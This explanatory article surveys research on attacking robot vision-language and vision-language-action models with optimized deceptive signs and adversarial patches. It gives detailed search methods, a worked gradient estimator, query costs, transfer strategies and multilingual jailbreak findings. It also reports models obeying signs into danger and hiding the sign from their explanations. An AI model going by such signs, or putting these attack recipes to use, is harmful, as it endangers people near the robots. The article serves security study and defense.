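The 47-point jump probably overstates the effect of color. The plain-color test used every phrase on the list, so its 25.5% appears to be an average over good and bad phrases, while the full search's figure is for its best combination. If so, some of the improvement came from picking the best phrase. Still, the driving example shows that color alone can decide the outcome. Alvaro Cardenas told UC Santa Cruz that the team doesn't yet understand why, which makes it hard for defenders to write a rule against the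 effect. In this respect, a deceptive sign behaves a little like an adversarial patch.

In the opposite test, Burbano and colleagues let the colors vary but took the phrase from *SceneTAP*'s method instead of the search. For both tasks, they used a phrase from a case where that method had missed the best wording. The attack on GPT-4o then succeeded 6.3% of the time for landing and never for tracking. *SceneTAP*'s method had succeeded 77% of the time on tracking overall, so the zero probably reflects an unusually bad phrase. Still, it shows that varying the colors could not make up for a bad phrase.

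Wording also mattered a great deal in other experiments. *Extended to Reality* (2026) compared several styles of text on objects placed in 3D scenes. Open instructions to disregard earlier orders succeeded 66.9% of the time and hints 44.6%, although the hints looked more plausible in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues found an even larger difference among the printed notes in their fruit-sorting experiment. Notes that claimed authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o, depending on how the operator had phrased the task. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded on any model.

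The rooftop sign worked even though it was closer to a label than to an order, probably because the drone had to judge for itself which roof was safe and the sign seemed relevant, whereas the sorting robot's operator had already told it where the fruit should go, so a label added nothing. If so, robots with precise orders are harder to mislead with a label. But spelling out the sorting rule in full made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable to notes that rewrote the rule.

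### Scenes the search had not seen

Burbano and colleagues also tested the finished signs on photographs they had not used in the search. For landing, the search used pictures of two buildings in one city, while the new pictures showed buildings in various cities. Against GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well as before, succeeding 71.4% of the time for landing, 91.0% for tracking and 81.9% for driving. Without a sign, the rates were 0%, 0% and 2.1%.

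Against InternVL, the signs succeeded on between 51% and 67% of new photographs. Subtracting the rate without a sign leaves an effect of 30 percentage points for landing, 52 for tracking and 18 for driving. The tracking sign's success rate fell the most, from 92.5% on the photographs used in the search.

Optimizing a sign to work on many photographs makes it reusable. When the researchers instead fitted a separate sign to each landing photograph, the success rate on GPT-4o rose to 84.4% for those photographs but fell to 48.4% on new ones. An attacker who tailors a sign to one view therefore gains about 12 points if the robot sees that view and loses 23 if it sees a different one, so tailoring makes sense only against a robot that always sees the same thing.

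Another result is a reason not to read these figures too closely. When the researchers used software to add rain to the landing and tracking photographs, the signs' success rate against InternVL rose by about 10 points on both tasks. Rain shouldn't make a sign more convincing. It may have made InternVL choose badly whether or not it saw a sign, but the researchers don't give a rate for rain without one. If that isn't the explanation, differences of 10 points in this study may be mostly noise.

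### On paper and in simulated flight

Burbano and colleagues ran a physical test with a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second car stood in its way, so the right answer was to stop. They ran the search on photographs of the corridor, printed the resulting signs and fixed them to the second car or beside it. Then they took new photographs with the robot's camera, varying the light and the positions, and asked the VLM what the robot should do.

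With no sign, GPT-4o told the robot to go ahead 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the second car and 92.5% with a sign beside the car. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the second car and 42.1% with it beside the car. In one example, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the robot might hit something, but then treated the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed.

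This shows that the signs still mislead the model after being printed and photographed with an ordinary camera. It doesn't show how often a moving robot would crash, because the rates come from the model's answers to photographs. A robot that queries the model again every second might stop after one bad answer, or it might get the same bad answer each time.

The comparison without a sign is also flawed because the researchers removed the object that had held the sign, so nobody knows how the models would have responded to a blank sheet in the same place. A sheet fixed to the second car might have made the car harder to recognize. This is unlikely to explain much of GPT-4o's result, because its reasoning referred to the words and the sign beside the car worked at least as well. A blank sheet would have been a more important check for InternVL, where the sign beside the car added only 25 points.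 Samarakoon and colleagues did include a harmless note as a control, and it never produced the attacker's outcome on any of their three models.

In 92% of simulated runs, a sign led the drone to fly to the debris-covered roof, even as the altitude, angle and light changed during the flight. But every run replayed the same path over the same two roofs, so the 92% measures how reliably one sign works in one place. The 71% rate on photographs of unfamiliar cities is a better guide to how a sign would do on a roof chosen at random.

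### Are better readers easier to mislead?

GPT-4o was the more reliable of the two models when no sign was present, but it was also easier to mislead on new photographs. Burbano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to its better text recognition. GPT-4o can still read a sign that is poorly suited to a scene. This would put defenders at a disadvantage, because each generation of models reads better than the last, so manufacturers would make their robots easier to attack by upgrading them.

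The explanation is plausible as far as it goes, since a model can't obey a sign it can't read. But reading is only half of what has to happen. Samarakoon and colleagues separated the two halves by checking how often each model's reasoning mentioned the note, and how often the attack succeeded when it did:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Attack succeeded when mentioned | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
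| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The overall rate is the product of the other two. Gemini mentioned the notes far more often than GPT-4o but deferred to them less, and the two ended up about equally vulnerable. If Qwen had mentioned the notes as often as Gemini and deferred no more than it did, the attacks would still have succeeded only 11% of the time. Most of Qwen's advantage over Gemini therefore came from what it did with the text. (A model may of course read a note without mentioning it.)

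Models that read text better can even be harder to mislead with it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated word lay next to an object, and asked models to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. As a control, they covered up the writing. Three LLaVA models shared an image encoder but had language models of different sizes. The misleading word lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points in the two smaller models and by 14 in the largest, although larger language models were generally better at understanding the text. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

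The model that sent a drone to a crowded roof almost never mistook a clock for a taxi because of a sticky note. The difference is probably that a sign about a roof could be relevant to whether the roof is safe, while a word on a sticky note is no reason to think a clock is something else. Robot makers therefore can't assume that a model will resist misleading signs because it does well on object naming.

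### What tests of newer models show

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a search like CHAI's against the leading models of late 2026, but two recent studies cover parts of the question.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to guess where photographs were taken. They used an image editor to produce several versions of each scene, including one with selected text removed and one with text pointing to a place on another continent. The false text raised the typical error from 282 km on the original photographs to 1,347 km. It also moved every model's guesses toward the false place on average, compared with the version with selected text removed. The share of guesses within 50 km of the false place was 11.5% for GPT-4o, 13.8% for the newer GPT-5.4, 11.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

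Models were therefore still vulnerable after two years of progress, which had perhaps not helped OpenAI's models at all. Models had also not become steadily easier to mislead, contrary to what the better-reader explanation would suggest. Size did not protect them either, since the largest Qwen3-VL model followed the false text more often than a much smaller one (16.9% against 9.6%). However, guessing a location is very different from controlling a robot, and the models had to answer at once without reasoning. Genuine text helped all 20 models, so a model that learned to ignore signs would have done worse on ordinary photographs.

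The other study does involve robots and current models, but no deceptive signs. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six VLMs harmless-sounding instructions in scenes containing a hazard, such as a request to put everything that needs cooling into a fridge when one item is a *Salmonella* culture. Alt posed the same tasks in several forms, from a question in a chat to control of a simulated robot arm. The models chose the dangerous action 14% of the time in chat and 47% of the time when they controlled the arm.

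The whole increase came from three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every form of the test, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. In 73% of the dangerous episodes, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead, much as GPT-4o did in the corridor.

Alt's results give some reason to expect that the best commercial models would now resist a sign directing them into visible danger. They also suggest that photographs are a poor test for open models, since a model that answers a question safely may act differently when it controls the machine. Some open models, including InternVL according to UC Santa Cruz, can run on a robot's own hardware, so a drone could keep using one if it lost its connection to a data center in an emergency. A manufacturer using either commercial or open models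 has no published figure for how its robots would respond to an optimized sign, and would have to run the search itself to get one.

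## How many queries an attack needs and what they cost

Published searches for attacks on robots have used anywhere from a few dozen trials to 204,800. The number depends mostly on how many possible attacks there are to choose from, how much information each failed attempt provides, and what counts as one trial, so the range doesn't mean that some robots are thousands of times harder to attack than others.

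### Why the counts differ so much

A program has far more options to search through for a patch than for a sign. In the tests in *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), OpenVLA, an open VLA that researchers often use as a target, took images of 224 by 224 pixels. A patch covering 5% of such an image has about 2,500 pixels with three color values each, or about 7,500 numbers to set. ZOO, a black-box method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, nudges one number up and down and records how the output changes. Doing this for every number in the patch takes about 15,000 queries and gives the attacker the direction of only one small improvement.

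Later methods can use fewer queries. NES, which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2018, changes all the numbers at random at once. The attacker can then take as few samples as they like, though fewer samples give a rougher estimate of the direction. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced PAIR, the method CHAI adapted. PAIR doesn't need a direction, because a language model proposes wordings that already make sense.

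Attackers can also learn more from some failed attempts than from others. CHAI records only whether the model gave the attacker's answer for each photograph, so a sign that fails on all of them scores zero even if it nearly worked. A VLA outputs a movement as a list of numbers, so an attacker who sees them can measure how close each attempt came to working.

In *AdvNav*, Li and Jiang (2026) measured how much an attack improves with better feedback. Their program looks for visual noise that makes a navigating robot miss its destination. It succeeded on 30.9% of routes when it received only a measure of how badly each journey had gone, 45.7% when it received only the probability the robot's model gave to each move, and 47.9% when it received both. Probabilities help because they show when noise has almost changed the robot's move. Suppose the model gives the correct turn a probability of 70%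 and the most likely wrong turn 20%. Noise that changes these to 50% and 45% leaves the route the same, but the program can detect that the wrong turn has become more likely.

A "query" can be a single image or an entire robot run, such as a journey through a building or a household task that takes a robot arm about 180 movements. Sixty-eight journeys may therefore take much more computing than 68 images.

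### Estimating a direction from outputs alone

The largest of these searches is DURA, a program that designs patches for VLAs. Han, Yao and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026) built it around a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. DURA adds noise to an ordinary picture and uses the generator to restore it, adjusting the picture at each step toward one that makes the robot move as the attacker wants. The finished patch looks more like a normal picture than colored static.

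A white-box attacker can calculate the right nudge from the model's internals. A black-box attacker has to estimate it, and DURA does this with a *score-function estimator*, a technique from reinforcement learning. Let u be the list of numbers that describes the current picture in compressed form. The program makes K noisy variants of it:

z_k = √α × u + √(1 − α) × ε_k

Here ε_k is a list of random numbers that average zero, and α sets how much of the original picture remains. The program pastes each variant into camera images, submits them to the VLA and computes a loss L_k, which is the squared distance between the movement the model outputs and the movement the attacker wants. The estimated direction is

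g = (1/K) × Σ_k (L_k − b) × (√α / √(1 − α)) × ε_k

where b is a reference level that makes the estimate less erratic. The program subtracts a multiple of g from u and starts again.

This example uses two variants and invented numbers. Suppose two numbers, brightness and redness, describe the picture, and the attacker wants a robot arm to stay still. Let α be 0.5, so that the fraction in the formula equals 1, and let b be 0.8.

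| Variant | Random change (brightness, redness) | Loss | Loss minus b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2, +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5, +1 | 1.0 | +0.2 | −0.1, +0.2 |

The average of the two products is g = (−0.15, +0.15). Subtracting 2g from u raises brightness by 0.3 and lowers redness by 0.3. This moves the picture toward the variant that kept the arm stiller and away from the other.

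The method works because moving u changes how likely the program is to draw each variant but doesn't change any variant's loss. If q(z | u) is the probability density of drawing variant z, the slope of the average loss is

∇E[L] = E[ L × ∇ log q(z | u) ]

For this kind of noise, ∇ log q equals the fraction in the formula times ε. g therefore equals the true slope when averaged over enough variants, without anyone looking inside the model. The reference level b drops out because ε averages to zero.

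With only two variants, the direction is mostly luck. In the example, redness may have had nothing to do with the difference in loss. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of variants, so halving it takes four times as many queries. This is the main reason black-box searches for patches need so many queries.

### What 204,800 queries achieved

By default, DURA tests 2,048 variants per update and makes 100 updates, so one patch takes 204,800 queries. Han and colleagues tested the patches on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for robot arms. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm failed its task.

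| Type of task | No patch | Ordinary picture | DURA patch (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 15.3% | 27.0% | 100% |
| Identifying objects | 11.6% | 38.0% | 96.0% |
| Reaching a stated goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| Long, multi-step tasks | 46.3% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |

An attacker can put up an ordinary picture without any search, so an optimized patch should be compared with that. Optimizing the patch raised the failure rate by 46.5 percentage points on average, but the gain ranged from 73 points on spatial tasks to 13 on long ones, where almost any picture seemed to make the arm fail. On π0-FAST, another open VLA, black-box patches made every run fail, compared with 20.8% of runs for an ordinary picture.

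These rates count any failure, so an arm that drops a cup counts the same as one that does what the attacker wanted. Han and colleagues therefore also measured how many of OpenVLA's movements matched the attacker's target, such as staying still. With the black-box patch, 67% matched, compared with 25% without a patch, so the patch was mostly controlling the arm rather than just disturbing it.

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need to search at all. Yan and colleagues scattered black and white specks over OpenVLA's camera images, and it failed 85% of its LIBERO tasks. When they added random characters to the written instruction, it failed 82% of the tasks. They don't give a failure rate without an attack, but Han and colleagues report 23.5% for the same model and benchmark, which suggests that the interference caused most of these failures. However, this attacker needs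 access to the camera feed or the instruction, while an attacker with a patch only has to place it in the camera's view.

Han and colleagues also varied the number of queries per update. With 128 queries per update (12,800 in all), the patch made 49% of runs fail, and with 2,048 it made all of them fail. The 100% failure rate matches the result for spatial tasks but not the 86.0% average, so the test probably covered only spatial tasks. If so, the smallest number of queries raised the failure rate 22 percentage points above that of an ordinary picture, and using sixteen times as many raised it another 51 points.

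More queries didn't help every method. Han and colleagues adapted an older attack to use NES, adjusting the patch's pixels directly, and gave it the same query budgets. It stayed between 40% and 48% across them. After 204,800 queries, it averaged 42.3% over all four types of task, less than three points better than an ordinary picture. Someone who specialized in NES might have done better, but the result suggests that searching among natural-looking pictures matters at least as much as the number of queries.

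The model may process more than one image for each of the 204,800 queries. DURA pastes each variant into a batch of camera images, and Han and colleagues used batches of 16 when they timed the program. They don't make clear whether a query is one image or a whole batch. If it is a batch of 16, the model processes about 3.3 million images per patch.

Attackers don't have to pay for black-box queries to target OpenVLA or π0-FAST, however, because anyone can download both models. With access to the internals, DURA reached high success rates within minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), and its finished white-box patches made every run fail. The black-box figure matters for VLAs that developers keep private.

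Han and colleagues also tried a printed patch on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, as it moved a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into the camera's view, resumed when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops. But they report no success rate for the arm and didn't show it an ordinary picture for comparison.

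### When each trial is a whole journey

AdvNav needs far fewer trials, but each one is a complete journey through a simulated building. In each round, the program adds ten patterns of haze-like noise, one at a time, to the best haze found so far. It sends the robot along the route with each version and keeps the best one if it beats the previous best. It then combines and randomly alters the most successful patterns to make the next ten. The limit is 20 rounds, or 200 journeys per route.

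Li and Jiang's AdvNav attack mainly targeted HAMT, a model that follows written directions through a building. It made HAMT fail on 49.7% of the routes the model had completed without noise. The search took an average of 6.77 rounds at about 32 seconds each, or less than four minutes. This average must leave out at least some failed searches, because if those had all run for 20 rounds, they alone would have pushed it above 10.

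Allowing more journeys would probably not have helped much. On a sample of routes, the success rate was 36% with a limit of 60 journeys and 47% with a limit of either 200 or 300. A much simpler search also did fairly well. Li and Jiang covered part of the robot's view with a black rectangle, searched only for the best place to put it, and succeeded on 38.7% of routes.

An attacker on the street can't use AdvNav as it stands. It changes every frame of the camera feed and nothing in the scene, so the attacker would need access to the robot's software or a way to dirty its lens in exactly the right pattern. It also relies on the model's action probabilities and on simulator scores for how far the robot stopped from its goal and how efficient its route was. A manufacturer testing its own robot has all this information, unlike a passer-by, who has none of it. Li and Jiang present AdvNav partly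 as a testing tool, and its budget is better evidence of what a test requires than of what an attack requires.

### Training an attacker in advance

Each of these programs starts from scratch every time. The alternative is to train a model to produce attacks, which takes more work at the start but very little afterwards. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to rewrite the instructions that people give to robot arms. For each instruction, the trained model may use its editing tools up to four times and change at most 200 characters. It chooses its edits without trial runs on the robot.

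Wu and colleagues tested it on six VLAs. Edits averaging 13 characters cut the share of tasks completed from 93.9% to 73.3%. The share fell by about 49 percentage points for tasks that test whether the arm reaches a stated goal, but by only 9 points for tasks about spatial relations or identifying objects. They trained separate agents for other kinds of harm. One made the robots take 55% more movements, and another raised violations of limits, such as collisions and excessive force, by 33%.

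The editing tools can replace a word or swap one attribute for another, so in some of these failures the robot may have correctly obeyed an altered instruction and therefore failed the original task. The attack also requires someone to change the operator's instruction before it reaches the robot, which no sign or patch can do. It is relevant to physical attacks because a similar agent might learn to write deceptive signs.

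The training used 28 tasks with eight episodes each, on a VLA called π0.5. The model first learned from examples produced by GPT-5 mini, a commercial language model. It then tried several edits of the same instruction on the simulated robot, and the training reinforced the edits that worked better than the others. DURA's formula applies the same principle to a picture instead of the attacker's own behavior. Wu and colleagues state in the model card that the published version had completed 150 steps of this training, but they don't report the total number of robot runs or the computing time.

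Training the agent improved its attacks surprisingly little. GPT-5 mini, with the same tools but no special training, reduced task completion by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained agent. In the 60-run test on π0.5, that difference is about one run. The trained agent made fewer than half as many character edits, which would matter if somebody checked the instructions. When Wu and colleagues left out the examples from GPT-5 mini, task completion dropped by only 8.7 points.

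Attackers don't have to pay for the training, because they can download the three trained agents from the *SABER* project page, at about 75 megabytes each. Robot makers can download them too, so publishing the agents has made both attacking and testing cheaper.

### What the queries cost in money

Burbano and colleagues don't give a total number of queries for CHAI, but the number of images they used allows a rough guess. Their hundred or so images had to cover three tasks, with separate sets for searching and testing, so each search probably used about 20. Testing ten phrases on 20 images takes 200 queries. If the second stage tried 100 signs on each image, it took another 2,000.

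Prices vary between suppliers and change often, so the following table assumes round figures. A question about a photograph costs half a cent through a commercial interface. A rented GPU costs $3 an hour and can run a VLA at ten queries a second. The trained *SABER* agent takes ten seconds to edit an instruction.

| Attack | One trial | Trials | Cost at assumed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, one sign | One question about a photograph | 2,200 (assumed) | $11 |
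| DURA, smallest budget, rented GPU | One VLA query | 12,800 | $1 |
| DURA, default budget, rented GPU | One VLA query | 204,800 | $17 |
| DURA, default budget, commercial interface | One VLA query | 204,800 | $1,024 |
| AdvNav, average search | One simulated journey | 68 | $0.18 |
| AdvNav, longest search | One simulated journey | 200 | $0.53 |
| *SABER*, agent already trained | One use of an editing tool | Up to 4 | $0.01 |

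If each DURA query covers 16 images, the default budget costs 16 times as much, or $273 on a rented GPU and about $16,000 through a commercial interface. CHAI would cost more against DriveLM, which queries its VLM several times per decision. Training an agent like *SABER*'s might cost a few hundred dollars. For example, if each of the 150 steps used 32 robot runs of 30 seconds, the training would take 40 hours and cost $120 per GPU.

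Even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of five, the price of queries would deter hardly anyone in the case of signs or open models. Only a search for a patch against a private VLA would cost enough to put off a casual attacker. The estimates leave out the labor of setting up the search and collecting photographs, which probably costs more than the queries. They are also too low if the published settings don't work on the first attempt. Li and Jiang tried 16 combinations of rounds and patterns before choosing one.

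Queries may also get cheaper. If the price of a query fell tenfold, the $1,024 search would cost about $102. But cheaper models don't directly help an attacker, who has to query the model the robot uses. The price of those queries may not fall until the robot's maker switches to a cheaper model.

### A copy of the model or a robot in the street

All of these prices are for an attacker who has a copy of the model or can query the same one through a commercial interface. Searching on a robot in service would be far harder. If an attacker held up a screen in front of a working robot arm and showed it a new variant of a patch every second, DURA's default search would take 57 hours. The attacker would also see only how the arm moved, not the exact numbers that the estimator needs. With a drone that lands on a roof only in an emergency, the attacker might get only one trial.

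An attacker in the street can therefore make perhaps a handful of attempts, and risks getting caught each time. That may be enough for handwritten notes like those of Samarakoon and colleagues, which needed no search, but not for any of the searches in the table. The difficulty of getting a copy of a robot's model protects the robot much more than the price of queries does. Commercial and open models offer little of this protection. But if the robot's maker has retrained a model privately, the attacker has to buy or steal one of the robots, or search on a similar model and hope that the attack transfers.

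The robot's maker always has the robot, and can usually test it in simulation and record more than an outsider sees. This gives the maker an advantage with patches if it also has the model's internals, because DURA then finds stronger patches and takes only minutes. CHAI's white-box results suggest that the internals help much less with signs. A maker that relies on a commercial VLM may also have to pay as much per query as an attacker does.

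## Reusing one attack across models and languages

An attacker who can't get a copy of a robot's model may be able to get a related one. If an attack developed on the related model also works on the robot, the attacker doesn't have to query the robot's own model, and keeping that model private protects the robot much less.

Reuse also spreads the cost of a search. Suppose a search costs $100 and each placement costs $20 in materials and travel. The total is $120 for a single placement, but only $21 per placement for a hundred. If the attack works 90% of the time, each success costs about $23. If it works only 15% of the time on a different model, each success costs $140, nearly all of it for placements. An attacker who reuses an attack widely should therefore care more about how well it transfers than about the price of the search.

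### Making a patch on one model to use on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes a patch on a *source* model, usually an open one with visible internals, and then uses it on a *target* model. Early patches for VLAs pushed the source's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. These patches depend on how the source encodes movement, which varies from model to model. Three newer attacks interfere earlier, when the model converts the camera image into numbers called features.

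*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces UPA-RFAS, which searches for a patch that pushes the image's features away from those of the clean image and draws the model's attention to the patch. The search also adds faint noise that works against the patch, so that it keeps only effects that withstand the noise. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces EDPA, which also separates the patched image's features from the clean image's and disrupts the match between the image and the operator's instruction. EDPA needs access to the internals of the encoders but not to those of the rest of the model.

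*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that every VLA controlling a robot arm has to locate the gripper in the picture before moving it toward a cup, for example. The attack weakens the features of the real arm and gives a patch the features of an arm, so the model plans its movements from the wrong starting point. The finished patches look like pieces of robot arm, with joints and metal surfaces.

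Based on the published settings, these searches process between about 100,000 images (VLA-Hijack) and 800,000 (EDPA). That costs $8 to $67 at the GPU price and speed assumed earlier. The program also has to calculate how each pixel affects the result, which might triple the cost.

Lu, Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Suppose that a fixed linear map, A, converts the source's features for any image into roughly the target's features. If a patch moves the source's features by Δz, it moves the target's by some Δg, where

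‖Δg‖ ≥ σ × ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a change, and ε bounds how much the map's error changes when the patch appears. If σ is 0.6 and ε is 2, a patch that moves the source's features by 10 units moves the target's by at least 4. If σ is 0.1 instead, the formula doesn't guarantee that the target's features move at all.

A linear map explained about 65% of the measured variation in the target model's features, and the strongest patterns in the two models matched almost perfectly. These measurements don't establish the guarantee, because σ depends on the weakest match. But they make it plausible that a patch will transfer if it concentrates on patterns the models share. Even if it does, the robot may complete its task despite somewhat distorted features.

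### Transfer works best within a family

All three groups tested their patches on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which the arm failed, averaged over task types. The noise patch consists of random colors and is made without any search.

| Attack | Source | Target | No patch | Noise patch | Transferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack | One version of OpenVLA | Three other versions | 29% | 34% | 100% |
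| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA | UniVLA | 5% | 7% | 74% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA | CronusVLA | 8% | 10% | 21% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 2% | – | 94% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per type of task | 3% | – | 57% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | π0 | 8% | – | 14% |
| EDPA | Target's own base model | OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 75% |
| EDPA | Target's own base model | OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 30% |
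| EDPA | Target's own base model | π0 | 15% | 19% | 24% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more reliable retrained version of OpenVLA, so the highest rates in the table are for models very closely related to the source. Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.6% over 11 targets, but three of those are versions of OpenVLA. Without them, the average is 47%, compared with 8% for noise. The effect is still large, and most of it comes from UniVLA.

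UniVLA is also related to OpenVLA, since both were built from the same open VLM, Prismatic-7B, as Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. But this shared origin doesn't fully explain why patches transfer. The best of the older patches, which targeted movements, made other versions of OpenVLA fail 96% of the time but UniVLA only 18%. VLA-Hijack transferred from OpenVLA to UniVLA because it targeted features, and it also worked in the opposite direction. CronusVLA's failure rate stayed below 30% on every type of task, whichever model the patch came from.

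Attacks also transfer better between models trained on similar tasks. Lu, Yu and colleagues made their simulated patch on a version of OpenVLA trained for long tasks. It made the OpenVLA-OFT model trained for long tasks fail 97% of the time, while the models trained for the other three types of task failed 34% to 57% of the time. When they made the patch from recordings of real robots instead, the average failure rate for these four models fell from 57% to 39%. Doubling that patch's area from 5% to 10% of the image raised the average to 79%, though a patch that size may also cause failures just by hiding part of the scene.

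To test how little access an attacker needs, Pang and colleagues gave theirs no VLA, only the public VLM from which developers had built the robot's model. OpenVLA normally completed 69% of its tasks. A noise patch cut this to 49%, and patches made on the VLM it was built from cut it to between 33% and 41%. Patches made on LLaVA, another open VLM, cut it to about 45%, and patches made on PaliGemma did little more than noise. Using the right VLM therefore lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points more than a noise patch, which anyone can make because it takes no optimization.

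These results also show that a noise patch can lower success rates considerably, though the effect varies between experiments. Noise reduced UniVLA's success rate by 26 points in Pang and colleagues' tests but by only 2 in Fu and colleagues'. Much of the difference may be because Pang and colleagues put their patches in random positions, where they sometimes cover the object the robot needs. Transfer results without a comparison with noise, such as those for UPA-RFAS in the table, may overstate what the optimized pattern adds.

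Related models most obviously share a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into features. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks on LLaVA worked best when researchers optimized them on the encoder LLaVA uses. The best attack made on a very different encoder succeeded 19.6% of the time. However, having encoders of the same general type doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer well. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested four encoders descended from or modeled on CLIP, using patches made for models that process infrared images. The patches transferred much better between some pairs than between others.

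### Where transfer fails

π0 and its relatives resisted nearly every transferred patch. UPA-RFAS raised π0's failure rate by 6 percentage points, and the best of the older patches raised it by 3.5. EDPA patches made on π0's own base model did only about 5 points more damage than noise. Han and colleagues, who developed DURA, got a similar result when they used UPA-RFAS for comparison on π0-FAST. The arm failed in 14.5% of runs with no patch, 20.8% with an ordinary picture and 26.0% with UPA-RFAS. Just over half of the increase came from having any picture in view.

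One explanation, suggested by Xu and colleagues, is that OpenVLA's encoder relies too heavily on what robot arms look like, because nearly every training image showed one from a similar viewpoint. π0's developers also trained it on images from a camera on the arm's wrist, which gave it more variety. Pang and colleagues found that transfer nearly vanishes when further training has changed the inherited features a lot, or when the model builds each movement through repeated small refinements, which smooth out the disturbance. The smoothing explanation fits π0 but not π0-FAST, which outputs action tokens instead, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

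A model that resists transferred patches may still be vulnerable to attackers who can query it directly. DURA made π0-FAST fail every run when given direct query access. Resistance to transfer protects a robot only if its maker also keeps attackers from querying or copying the model.

A manufacturer could defend against reused patches by building on an uncommon VLM or heavily retraining a common one. But manufacturers choose popular models because they work well, and a determined attacker could prepare a patch for each popular base model and put up several. The extra searches would cost little compared with going to the site.

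The property that makes a patch reusable also helps defenders detect it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compared several transferable patches and found that all of them distort the model's view of the robot's body. A patch can't change the readings from the robot's joint sensors, so the robot can compare where its arm is with where the model appears to place it. When Wang and colleagues altered patches to evade this check, the patches did less damage.

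This repair covers a whole family of attacks rather than one patch at a time. It wouldn't help a driverless car that can't see its own body, and it might miss a patch that hides only the cup, because the model could still see the arm. But an attacker who wants a patch to work on many robots has to rely on something the robots have in common, and a defender who identifies it can protect all of them.

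### Signs on other models

It is easier to see why signs would transfer, since words mean much the same to every model that can read them. Burbano and colleagues ran separate searches for GPT-4o and InternVL, so their success rates are for signs fitted to each model. Samarakoon and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer, because they tested the same set of hand-written notes on several models. The notes worked about as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash as on GPT-4o, but far less often on Qwen3-VL-32B. Good wording can therefore work on models from different companies without a new search, though it works less often on some models.

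Colors may transfer less well between models, because optimizing them for the landing task helped far more on GPT-4o than on InternVL. An attacker who practiced on InternVL, which is free to download, would be unlikely to find the colors that matter for GPT-4o, so the sign might lose much of its effect there. Poor transfer matters less here than it would for a patch, because the attacker can usually rent access to GPT-4o and finish the search on it for a few dollars.

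### Signs in other languages

Burbano and colleagues also tried signs in other languages on DriveLM running on GPT-4o. In the test scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and the model decided to brake when there was no sign. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English each made it decide to turn left, toward the pedestrians.

The model's explanations would have been little help to an investigator. For the Chinese and Spanish signs, they attributed the turn to the traffic signal and didn't mention a sign in another language. Only the explanation for the mixed sign also referred to an instruction to turn left. A manufacturer that searches its logs for robots obeying unexpected text could miss cases like the Chinese and Spanish ones.

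Burbano and colleagues conclude that CHAI generalizes across languages, but their three examples aren't enough to show this. They give no success rate for any language, and GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run. They also don't compare the signs with harmless text in the same languages. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, they claim only that multilingual attacks *can* produce safety violations. The examples support that claim, but they don't show how often a Spanish sign works compared with an English one.

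Older evidence suggests that safety training can be weaker in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 complied with less than 1% of the requests in English, but an attacker who could try several of these languages got answers to 79% of the requests. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results don't show how current chatbots behave.

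The results of translating harmful requests to GPT-4 are a poor guide to signs. Translation worked there by getting past the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A sign that tells a car to turn left contains nothing harmful to refuse, and the English version already works, so translation helps less. The languages that helped most with GPT-4 may even be bad choices for a sign, because a model first has to read the text from a photograph, and it has probably seen few photographs of text in those languages.

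### Does a filter have to cover every language?

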